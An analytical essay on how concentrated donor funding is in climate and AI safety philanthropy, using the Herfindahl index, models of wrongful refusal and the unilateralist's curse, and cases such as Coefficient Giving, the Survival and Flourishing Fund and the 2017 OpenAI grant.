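# Donor concentration in climate philanthropy and AI safety philanthropy

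## The two funding fields and how donor concentration is measured

Climate philanthropy is donated money meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions. AI safety philanthropy is donated money meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), excluding government spending and whatever AI companies spend on the safety of their own systems. Both fields depend heavily on a few very rich people and on foundations that hold older fortunes. Donor concentration is the degree to which a few parties supply or direct a field's money. It determines how many other funders a charity can try after a refusal, and it affects how much a new donor's gift adds.

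### Climate philanthropy

The Environmental Grantmakers Association, a network of funders, found that advocacy received 40 per cent of climate grants, more than three times the share of the next largest strategy, according to Kavate and Harris (2021) in *Giving for Climate Change & Clean Energy*. Clean electricity received more than any other sector in 2024, at $840 million or 13 per cent of sector-specific giving, as Menon and Dooley report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (2026).

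Large-scale climate giving in the United States dates from 2008, when the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations committed $1 billion over five years. The first two, endowed by the founders of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, were still the field's largest US foundations in 2014–2018. The newer donors are living billionaires. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, became the world's largest climate donor in 2020, when the $10 billion Bezos Earth Fund made its first gifts, worth nearly $800 million. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of a financial data company, gives through Bloomberg Philanthropies, whose Beyond Coal campaign relied largely on litigation. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has worked through Breakthrough Energy and the Gates Foundation. Breakthrough Energy, which backs clean-energy technology, shut its climate programme in March 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Climate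 Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025). The Gates Foundation, which mainly funds global health and development, made new climate commitments in 2020.

Much of this money passes through regrantors, organisations that receive grants from donors and pass the money on as grants of their own. The two main ones are Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, whose projects are mostly outside the United States. In 2014–2018, Energy Foundation received $385 million and ClimateWorks received $303 million. Kavate and Harris found that the two together received more than the other eight of the ten largest recipients combined. ClimateWorks, one of the largest handlers of climate grants, also compiles the field's best-known annual statistics on them.

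### AI safety philanthropy

The largest AI safety donor by far is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and Tuna's *Our Story* puts its giving since 2011 at more than $5 billion, most of it for other causes such as malaria. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and recommends its grants. For most of its history Coefficient worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), though it now advises other donors too.

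In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said Coefficient's AI safety grants pay for making the abilities of advanced AI systems visible, developing technical and policy safeguards, and training people to work on safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of each. Coefficient supported Cybench, a Stanford test of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and Redwood Research, which designs precautions meant to hold even if a model tries to subvert them. It also supports MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

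Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the calling service Skype, is the other long-standing individual donor. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises applications and evaluations before the donor makes the gifts. Its page *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* calls it a "virtual fund". The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking grants, profiles several other funders. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems.

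The newest large donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the AI company OpenAI. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*). The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, without giving a time frame (Fortune, 2026). In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, including AI resilience. That programme includes biosecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of it is AI safety philanthropy in the sense used here.

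The two groups of donors overlap slightly. The Packard Foundation and Tallinn both supported the AI Safety Fund, a research fund of just over $10 million that four AI companies helped start, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a climate round with $2–4 million of Tallinn's money.

### Source, vehicle and adviser

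A grant can involve up to three parties: the source is the person or endowment whose money it is, the vehicle is the organisation that pays the grant, and the adviser is whoever chooses it. For a typical Good Ventures grant, Moskovitz and Tuna are the source, Good Ventures is the vehicle and Coefficient's staff are the advisers. A field can have many sources and few advisers, or the reverse, so calling it "concentrated" is unclear without specifying whether the term refers to sources, vehicles or advisers.

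In climate philanthropy, ClimateWorks pools money from many donors. Grants from the Hewlett and Packard foundations in 2008 helped build it. Beasley (2023), in *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding*, names the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation among ClimateWorks' backers. Donors earmark much of what they give to ClimateWorks and Energy Foundation for specific projects, and the regrantors' staff decide how to use the rest.

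Tallinn's giving is the opposite case, with one donor and many advisers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes the 2025 round, in which twelve evaluators sat on three panels, named Main, Freedom and Fairness. For each application, each evaluator entered a curve estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn entered similar curves for how much to defer to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets into suggested grants, which Tallinn could then adjust. The panels disagreed widely. The Freedom panel recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI risk organisation, while the Main panel recommended $46,000 and the Fairness panel nothing. For the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, the Fairness panel recommended $318,000 and the Freedom panel $7,000. One person's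 fortune can evidently fund quite different judgements, but only for as long as that person wishes, since Tallinn sets the weights and makes the final decisions.

AI safety funding as a whole may be more concentrated among advisers than among donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, most of it waiting on "a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". The post is a recruitment notice for Coefficient, which has a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient also reports advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors besides Good Ventures. These donors can choose which of Coefficient's funds to support, and *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* says that their split between funds may differ from the one Coefficient thinks best. Within a fund, though, a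 new donor may not bring a new adviser.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is the top-n share, the share of a field's giving that comes from its n largest donors. It requires data on only a few donors, but it ignores how the money is divided among them and among the remaining donors.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, takes every donor into account. If the donors' shares of the total are s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is the sum of their squares:

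H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring gives large donors extra weight. H is 1 when a single donor gives everything and approaches 0 when there are many small donors. It is also the chance that two dollars picked at random from the field came from the same donor.

The effective number of donors is 1/H, which is the number of donors giving equal amounts that would produce the same H. With n equal donors, each has a share of 1/n, so H = n × (1/n)² = 1/n and the effective number is n. When donors give unequal amounts, the effective number is lower than the actual number of donors.

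If a hypothetical field has four donors with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, then H = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the effective number of donors is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. The table compares this field with two variations.

| Invented field | Shares (%) | Top-2 share | H | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant donor | 60, 20, 10, 10 | 80% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Two equal leaders | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 80% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
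| The dominant donor has left | 50, 25, 25 | 75% | 0.38 | 2.7 |

The Herfindahl index can distinguish a field with one dominant donor from a field with two equal leaders, but the top-2 share cannot. The last row shows a limitation of both measures. The field has lost 60 per cent of its money, yet its effective number of donors has risen, because both measures depend on donors' shares and not on the amounts they give. Funding resilience, a field's ability to keep its work funded when a donor leaves, gives less or changes priorities, therefore needs separate evidence.

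The index is useful even with incomplete data, because the largest donor's share alone sets upper and lower limits on it. Suppose that share is 60 per cent. H is lowest, just above 0.36, when the remaining 40 per cent comes from a very large number of small donors, which gives an effective number of about 2.8. H is highest, at 0.52, when the remainder all comes from one other donor, which gives an effective number of 1.9.

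It is harder to decide what counts as one donor. Two of the ten largest US climate funders in 2014–2018 belonged to branches of the same family. Nat Simons and Laura Baxter-Simons ran the Sea Change Foundation, and Liz Simons sat on the board of the Heising-Simons Foundation. Treating two donors with shares a and b as one raises H by 2ab, so the choice matters most when both shares are large. Regrantors also cause double counting. Kavate and Harris list Energy Foundation both among the top five funders and as the top recipient, so the same Hewlett dollar can be counted once when Hewlett gives it and again when Energy Foundation does. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* carries a similar caution about its own table, in which the row for Longview consists largely of money from other donors.

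H also depends on the layer at which it is measured. At the source layer, Tallinn's 2025 round has an H of 1. Grouped by who recommended the money, the round has four parts: $14.97 million from the Main panel, $13.99 million from the Freedom panel, $1.8 million from the Fairness panel and $3.58 million from a computed average of all the evaluators. Those shares give an H of about 0.37, or 2.7 effective advisers. This slightly overstates the number of effective advisers, because the computed average is not an independent recommendation.

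A donor's share also has to be stated with a year and a scope. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that sum includes global health and farm animal welfare. Its grants for technical AI safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Foundations gave $6 billion for climate in 2024, which is between a third and a half of the total in ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), because that total also includes gifts from individuals. A donor's share of foundation grants can therefore be two to three times its share of all climate giving.

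### Neglectedness

Neglectedness is how little others already spend on a problem. Some donors take it as a sign of what further money can achieve, because funding has diminishing returns. If early donors take the best opportunities, later donors are left with weaker ones. A common model is that the good done grows with the logarithm of total spending, S, so an extra dollar does good in proportion to 1/S. If two problems were equally important and equally easy to make progress on, an extra dollar would do twenty times as much good on the one with a twentieth of the funding.

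Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding for climate mitigation in 2023 was about 20 times that for AI safety in 2024, and used the comparison to argue that AI safety needs more donors. The ratio covers only donations, so it leaves out global investment in clean energy, which reached $2.2 trillion in 2025 according to Menon and Dooley, and AI companies' own safety budgets. Whether to count such money depends on whether it buys the same things that grants would.

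Tuna told Stanford PACS that a problem may be neglected "because it's genuinely hard to make progress on", which is why Coefficient considers importance and tractability (how readily effort produces progress) as well as neglectedness. Spending in a young field may also be low because there is not yet much to fund, so returns don't always fall steadily from the first dollar. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the 2025 letter that many of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated an organisation.

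### Where opinion divides

Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures hold a concentrated share of AI safety funding, and says other donors could correct their blind spots. Tuna sympathises with donors who would rather not build foundations and strategies from scratch, which she says can feel "very duplicative". The same organisation thus favours both independent judgement and shared staff and research, which are in tension.

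Part of the disagreement is about how concentrated each field is once regrantors and advisers are classified correctly. It is also unclear whether other donors replace the money when a large donor leaves or leave too, and whether additional donors bring their own approaches or hire the same advisers and fund the same groups. Neglectedness is also hard to judge when one donor supplies most of a small field's money. Low total funding might mean that another dollar would do an unusual amount of good, or that the main donor has looked at the remaining opportunities and turned them down.

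## The case for many independent donors

If a field has only one large donor, a good project may never recover when that donor rejects it by mistake. Jack Lewars, who founded the donor advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, argues against this kind of dependence in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). Comparing two hypothetical versions of 2027, he prefers one with a second organisation as large as today's Coefficient Giving to one where Coefficient has doubled in size. He thinks new fortunes from AI companies could fund the second organisation. He tells readers to discount his views because his firm and his small grantmaking fund could gain from such a change.

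Lewars judges concentration by whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. By that test, a long list of AI safety funders is little evidence against concentration because, by his account, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder.

### Pluralism in philanthropy

An older, scholarly version of the argument concerns democracy. In a 2013 essay, the political theorist Rob Reich gave two reasons for a democracy to welcome foundations. The pluralism argument is that foundations "help to diminish government orthodoxy" by spreading decisions about public goods among more people. The discovery argument is that they can take risks over longer periods than companies or elected officials can. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) reproduces both arguments.

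Reich was comparing foundations with the state and the market, and only his first argument, pluralism, clearly carries over to a comparison of many donors with one. A dominant foundation can challenge a government's orthodoxy, but it may establish an orthodoxy of its own. Discovery mostly requires patience and a tolerance for failure, which a single committed donor can have. According to Stanford PACS, Reich's later book *Just Giving* separates the two aims, making the decentralisation of power the proper aim of mass giving by individuals and discovery the aim of foundations. If that is right, ten billionaires with ten foundations would still fall well short of pluralism. Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a response to Reich, quotes his concession that "foundations are plutocratic" and allows only that the two values may soften the harm.

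Foundation leaders use the word "pluralism" more loosely. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *We disagree on many things but we speak with one voice* (2023), six of them called on all donors to engage in "the unfettered pursuit of their own mission, interests, and prerogatives". Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Framework for Philanthropic Pluralism* traces this position to the Rockefellers, who wanted the same freedom when they sought legal recognition for foundations. Critics feared that it would entrench the power of the rich. The six leaders were defending their own independence. A field in which one donor freely supplies 90 per cent of the money would satisfy their principle, so a case for spreading the money has to show what goes wrong when one donor supplies most of it.

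### Second opinions on refused projects

Suppose, for illustration, that each funder wrongly refuses 40 per cent of good projects. A second funder judging the same projects independently would cut the share that go unfunded from 40 per cent to 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), and a third would cut it to 6.4 per cent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models this effect by comparing a "polyarchy", in which a second judge may approve a project the first one refused, with a "hierarchy", in which both judges must approve it. If each judge approves a good project with probability p, the polyarchy approves it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². At p = 0.6, the polyarchy funds 84 per cent of good projects and the hierarchy 36 per cent. A foundation whose senior staff must sign off on each programme officer's choices resembles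 the hierarchy.

The polyarchy also approves more bad projects. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and each funder approves 60 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The first funder backs 12 good projects and 8 bad ones. The second chooses from the remaining 8 good and 72 bad projects, and backs about 5 good and 7 bad. Its choices are worse on average, although its judgement is just as sound. Its grants still do good overall if the benefit of a good project is more than 1.5 times the loss from a bad one. This condition is easy to meet if bad projects only waste their grants, but much harder if they do damage.

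The assumption that funders judge independently is less likely to hold. Suppose all three funders rely on a single judgement in a share c of cases, perhaps because they asked the same adviser, and judge separately in the rest. The chance that all three refuse a good project is then c × 0.4 + (1 − c) × 0.064.

| Cases in which the three funders rely on one judgement | Good projects that all three refuse |
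|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| 25% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 23.2% |
| All | 40% |

In this model c is also the correlation between any two funders' verdicts, so correlations between scientific grant reviewers' ratings give a rough idea of its size. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021) cites average correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes of the US National Science Foundation, and of 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. With correlations in this range, the formula gives a loss of about 12 to 25 per cent. The true loss would probably be smaller, because only shared errors contribute to it, and reviewers agree partly because they recognise real quality.

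Similar backgrounds may not make reviewers agree much more. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and most of the influences they found were small. Some evidence also suggests that chance matters most for strong applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82 per cent of the poorer cases but only 33–35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. This contrast depends partly on where the researchers drew the hypothetical funding line. The reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications.

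Funders with the same tastes can make the same mistakes even if they never confer. Suppose each funder refuses 10 per cent of good conventional projects and 70 per cent of good unusual ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a funder refuses 40 per cent of good projects on average. Three such funders, deciding separately, would all refuse only 0.1 per cent of the conventional projects but 34 per cent of the unusual ones. Adding donors would therefore cut the refusal rate by a smaller proportion for unusual projects, which most need a second opinion.

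The usual reply to Lewars is that new AI safety foundations would add little independent judgment, because they might hire from the same small circle or take Coefficient's advice, as other donors already do. Lewars accepts that hiring from a homogeneous pool would limit the benefit, but he thinks plenty of capable people work outside it, such as the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That example is more persuasive for global health than for AI safety, where a grantmaker needs to understand a young technical field. Lewars also regards Warren Buffett's 2006 decision to commit most of his giving to the Gates Foundation as a cautionary tale, because a separate foundation of similar size would have added an independent view.

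A single donor could instead appoint several independent judges, as Tallinn does through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sah and Stiglitz considered a general form of this objection, that a hierarchy can always decentralise itself and so should never do worse than a polyarchy. They replied that whoever keeps the right to intervene is also obliged to use it when circumstances call for it. The two arrangements become equivalent only if the person at the top firmly commits not to intervene. Tallinn has made no such commitment and can adjust his panels' results.

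As an easier remedy, some AI safety donors have considered letting many funders see the same applications. A participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* argued that the big funders are "composed of fallible humans" too. They might miss a project's dangers or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Sharing applications would help correct such errors, provided funders form their own opinions before seeing anyone else's.

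### Bargaining with one buyer

A grantee's bargaining power depends on what it can do if talks with a funder fail, so a second potential funder improves its position even if that funder never pays anything. Suppose a group wants $1 million for research, but a funder would rather pay it to run training courses. If the group would otherwise have to close, it will accept any plan it prefers to closing. If a second funder would pay $700,000 for the research, the group will switch to training only if it thinks the larger training programme is better than the smaller research programme.

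Lewars compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. He writes that one programme officer's uncertain judgement can virtually decide whether a grantee survives, and that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He adds that smaller organisations tend to follow the dominant funders' view of which causes and groups are worth evaluating. If so, some projects disappear before anyone applies for money, and the calculation of wrong refusals does not count them.

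Coefficient described the same problem from the funder's side in *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, written when it was still called Open Philanthropy. It reported that when staff suggest an activity, a grantee will occasionally respond with a major proposal for it, even if the grantee thinks, for good reasons, that the activity is a bad idea. A funder's casual interest can also lead applicants to plan extensively for work the funder never meant to support. The organisation therefore told staff to label passing thoughts as such, defer to the grantee's judgement, and get approval from grant decision-makers before expressing "strong interest" to an applicant.

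A funder's influence can be helpful, because its staff see many organisations at once and may notice gaps or duplicated work that a single group cannot. But Open Philanthropy was describing cases in which the grantee knew better and deferred anyway, and it called its own approach far from fully developed.

Some grantees protect themselves by limiting how much they take from any one donor. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. If a grantee's ceiling is a share k of its budget, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to accept k/(1 − k) dollars from Good Ventures. That is one dollar if the ceiling is 50 per cent, and 67 cents if it is 40 per cent. Small donors gain influence because the grantee cannot use the large donor's money without theirs. But when few other donors come forward, the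 ceiling keeps the group smaller than Good Ventures would be willing to make it. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

Lewars also doubts that one funder can suit every kind of grantee. A $100,000 grant to start an organisation needs a different speed, different checks and a different attitude to risk from a $100 million grant to expand one. Small organisations have reported long delays at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that funds global health projects of many sizes. Other organisations want money from donors who share their existing supporters' politics, and no single funder can meet that condition for all of them.

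Having more donors improves a grantee's position only if those donors decide independently. If two donors follow the same adviser, a group that loses the adviser's confidence may lose both of them.

### Criticising the main funder

A grantee who criticises its funder bears the risk alone, while everyone in the field benefits if the funder corrects a mistake. The risk grows with the grantee's dependence on that funder. Suppose a grantee that publishes a critical article has a 5 per cent chance of losing the funder's support. If that funder supplies 80 per cent of the grantee's budget, the expected loss is 4 per cent of the budget. If it is one of ten equal funders, the expected loss is 0.5 per cent. This difference can keep grantees quiet even without any threats, and the funder then hears less about its own errors.

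Open Philanthropy acknowledged that potential grantees often fear that criticism could jeopardise their funding. "By default, we do not get much pushback," it wrote, and it worried that it might be making mistakes that people already knew about but didn't want to mention. The admission deserves some weight because Open Philanthropy had little to gain from making it. But Open Philanthropy gave no count of how often this happens, and it could only guess at what people had not told it.

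The best-known account from critics comes from Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a paper criticizing the methods of research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining they had ever written. They lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to publish it, including one over whether funders from effective altruism, the movement behind much of AI safety philanthropy, would stop supporting them and their institutions. This is first-hand evidence that people feared retaliation, but it does not establish that a funder would have retaliated.

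Lewars's account of the strategy meetings is also anecdotal, and none of these accounts can show how common self-censorship is. People who stayed silent leave little record, and those who speak publicly may have unusually strong grievances. The accounts also don't compare AI safety with a field that has several large funders. Some of the problem exists wherever people ask for money. Open Philanthropy itself quotes an old saying that a philanthropist never again tells a bad joke, which applies as much to a small donor among many as to a sole donor.

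A dominant funder can take steps to get more candid feedback from its grantees. Open Philanthropy's list of remedies included periodic grantee surveys that allowed or required anonymity, and having staff ask grantees what they would say if they were complaining by the water cooler. One reader suggested cash prizes for grantees who changed the funder's mind on something important. Open Philanthropy replied that prizes could take a fair amount of work to get right and that it often wanted smaller comments about its processes.

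Open Philanthropy also found that other funders could be a good source of criticism, as could people "too powerful to care what we think". This directly supports having several large donors, because their staff can criticize Coefficient without risking their salaries. Grantees benefit less from having several donors if those donors discuss them with one another. Lewars wants funders to discuss projects so that a single enthusiastic funder doesn't back a harmful one, but those conversations could also spread one funder's poor opinion of a critic to all the others.

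## The case for one large, committed donor

A young field may need more money sooner than a group of smaller donors can easily provide. Coefficient Giving's staff make this case mainly by describing what they have done with Good Ventures' fortune. They would like other large donors to join them, so they are arguing for scale, commitment and expert staff. This supports concentration only if smaller donors cannot supply the same things together.

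### Large grants at short notice

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, describes several grants too large for most AI safety donors to make. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that seeks rigorous grounds for confidence that advanced AI systems will behave as intended. That is more than four times the total distributed in Tallinn's 2025 round. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

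Coefficient approved another grant even faster. Twelve days after a first conversation, it agreed to give an initial $10 million to help mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Existing grantees are also receiving more. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and a three-year renewal of $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. The renewal is more than double what Epoch AI received from Coefficient in the previous four years.

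Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It expects many new donors to enter the field, and hopes that the groups it helps grow today will be able to use those donors' money well.

Several donors can also fund a large budget together. FAR.AI, a research group, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Resolution obtained five times as much from a single funder within weeks of its launch. Having one funder also saves a founder's time. If each application and the reporting that follows took two weeks, five funders would take ten weeks. A shared application form could save much of that time without reducing the number of donors.

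Coefficient has gained some of its speed by shortening its investigations and requiring fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, whereas in 2016 every grant needed approval from both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's executive director. Removing a layer of approval lets through more good projects and more bad ones, and if Coefficient is the only funder, applicants don't have to persuade anyone else. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million give limited protection, because an organisation can hire well and need more computing power while its research is making no progress.

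A dominant donor can also be slow. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but delayed acting, partly to wait for more research, and that she regrets the delay. Coefficient's speed in 2026 reflects a policy it chose and could reverse.

### Specialist staff and new organisations

Employing expert grantmakers is a fixed cost that a large donor can spread over more grants. A hypothetical team costing $2 million a year would take 1 per cent of a $200 million budget but 20 per cent of a $10 million one. A donor with the smaller budget would probably hire generalists or follow someone else's recommendations. This is a good argument for sharing advisers, but separate donors can pay for the same advisers, as Coefficient's other clients already do.

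Small donors find it harder to create new organisations. A donor who waits for applications can choose only among the projects that people propose. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* instead seeks founders for missing AI safety institutions, using talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors. Coefficient thinks many potential founders work at leading AI companies. They are more likely to leave well-paid jobs if a funder can credibly promise several years of support. Open Philanthropy had earlier found that its willingness to fund a cause was "a major driver" of the opportunities it could find there.

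Resolution's founders, many of whom came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus, also argue for one large organisation. They plan to pursue several lines of research, any of which may fail, and expect progress in one to fill gaps in another. They think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so separate groups that exchanged ideas only every six months would have few chances to fill gaps in each other's work before then. A single organisation can also spread the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their most advanced models.

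But Resolution acknowledges that recruiting experienced researchers may worsen the shortage of people who can found other groups. It does not currently plan to take on researchers who need substantial mentoring, so some of its work will replace what its staff would have done elsewhere. It intends to give its research directors substantial autonomy, partly to preserve the variety of approaches found among small teams.

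### Accepting a high chance of failure

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one will certainly prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. A donor who makes one grant of the second kind will probably achieve nothing, but a donor who makes thirty has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9³⁰) if the outcomes are independent. Thirty donors making one grant each would give the field the same chance, but on average 27 of them would achieve nothing and some might give up, whereas a single large donor is more likely to keep giving after failures.

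Open Philanthropy explained this approach in a 2016 essay, saying that if the possible benefit was large enough, it would support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. It cited Katharine McCormick, whom the writer Jonathan Eig credits as the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. It also admitted that such stories may reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the successes and forget similar projects that failed.

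McCormick's example supports the case for independent donors at least as well as the case for dominant ones. She was one wealthy person who backed research that governments and other funders neglected. The essay advises minimising the number of people who decide on a grant, because compromises among many people seldom produce exceptional bets. But it also says that a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them is preferable to one where everyone must agree first. Ten donors who each decide alone would be closer to that world than one donor with a committee.

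The usual comparison with venture capital is also flawed, because an investor in a limited company can lose no more than the sum invested, whereas a grant can leave the world worse off. In a discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay that applies venture capital ideas to giving, one participant listed ways this could happen, including dangerous experiments, harmful publicity and fiercer competition among AI companies. If projects that risk such harm are common enough, having many willing funders becomes dangerous.

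### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. In one hypothetical example from climate policy, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The country with the most optimistic judgement determines the outcome, even if all twenty are unbiased and want what is best for the world.

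In their model, an action has a true value V, and each party estimates it with a random error. If V is negative, each party has some probability p of mistakenly estimating it as positive. When n parties judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does so rises to 23 per cent with five funders and 40 per cent with ten. Errors can be much more likely when the harm is less obvious. In one of the paper's examples, where the harm is as large as the typical error in estimating it, the chance of a mistaken action reaches about 50 per cent with four parties.

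This is the reverse of the advantage that many funders have in funding good projects that others wrongly refuse, and it also shrinks if funders make the same mistakes. The table compares three ways of deciding, assuming that each funder independently approves 5 per cent of harmful projects and 60 per cent of good ones.

| Who decides | Harmful projects funded | Good projects funded |
|---|---|---|
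| One funder | 5% | 60% |
| Any one of five funders | 23% | 99% |
| A majority of five funders | 0.1% | 68% |

A majority vote does better than a single funder on both counts. The curse is therefore a reason for funders to coordinate, and giving one of them all the money is a crude way to do that. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point using a deliberately silly rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule removes the group's bias towards action but does not protect against the tallest person's errors. However, voting would sacrifice much of the speed that Coefficient values.

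A merely dominant donor doesn't remove the curse either, because the formula depends on the number of funders, not their wealth. If one donor supplies 90 per cent of a field's money and nine others supply the rest, any of the ten can still fund a harmful $200,000 project. The dominant donor lowers the risk only if the others defer to it or can't afford the project.

Concentration helps more with expensive projects, which are prone to a reverse form of the curse that Bostrom and colleagues also discuss. Any member of a group can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. If a good project needs money from all ten donors, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the project has a 40 per cent chance of failing to start. A single donor able to pay the whole cost would have only a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing it. Small donors acting separately may thus be too ready to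 fund cheap, harmful projects and too slow to fund expensive, useful ones. In practice, the risk to expensive projects is smaller than this calculation suggests, since one donor can often cover another's share.

Funders can also correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if they were the only one in favour of a project. In one version of the model, a single party should proceed whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero, but with four parties, each should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise rejects the idea that the curse applies to everyone who acts alone. To make this adjustment, funders need some idea of how many others have considered the project, which they may not have if they don't tell each other what they have turned down.

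Others doubt that acting alone is a problem, as the title of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often brought progress that their contemporaries opposed. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that independent action may have been useful mainly where people were otherwise too deferential. If AI safety groups defer to Coefficient as much as Lewars reports, the field may be too deferential, and a few more independent funders could do more good than harm.

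### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the dominant donor in AI safety, made the field's most disputed grant when it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy received no shares. It expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and it was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of very large impact. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

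The following month, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that $30 million meant little to an organisation with $1 billion in pledges, and that what Open Philanthropy really gave for the seat was its endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Commenters replied that OpenAI hardly needed the endorsement because it already had famous founders and the staff it wanted, and that pledged money is not the same as money already received. Hoffman answered that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that he thought increased the risk.

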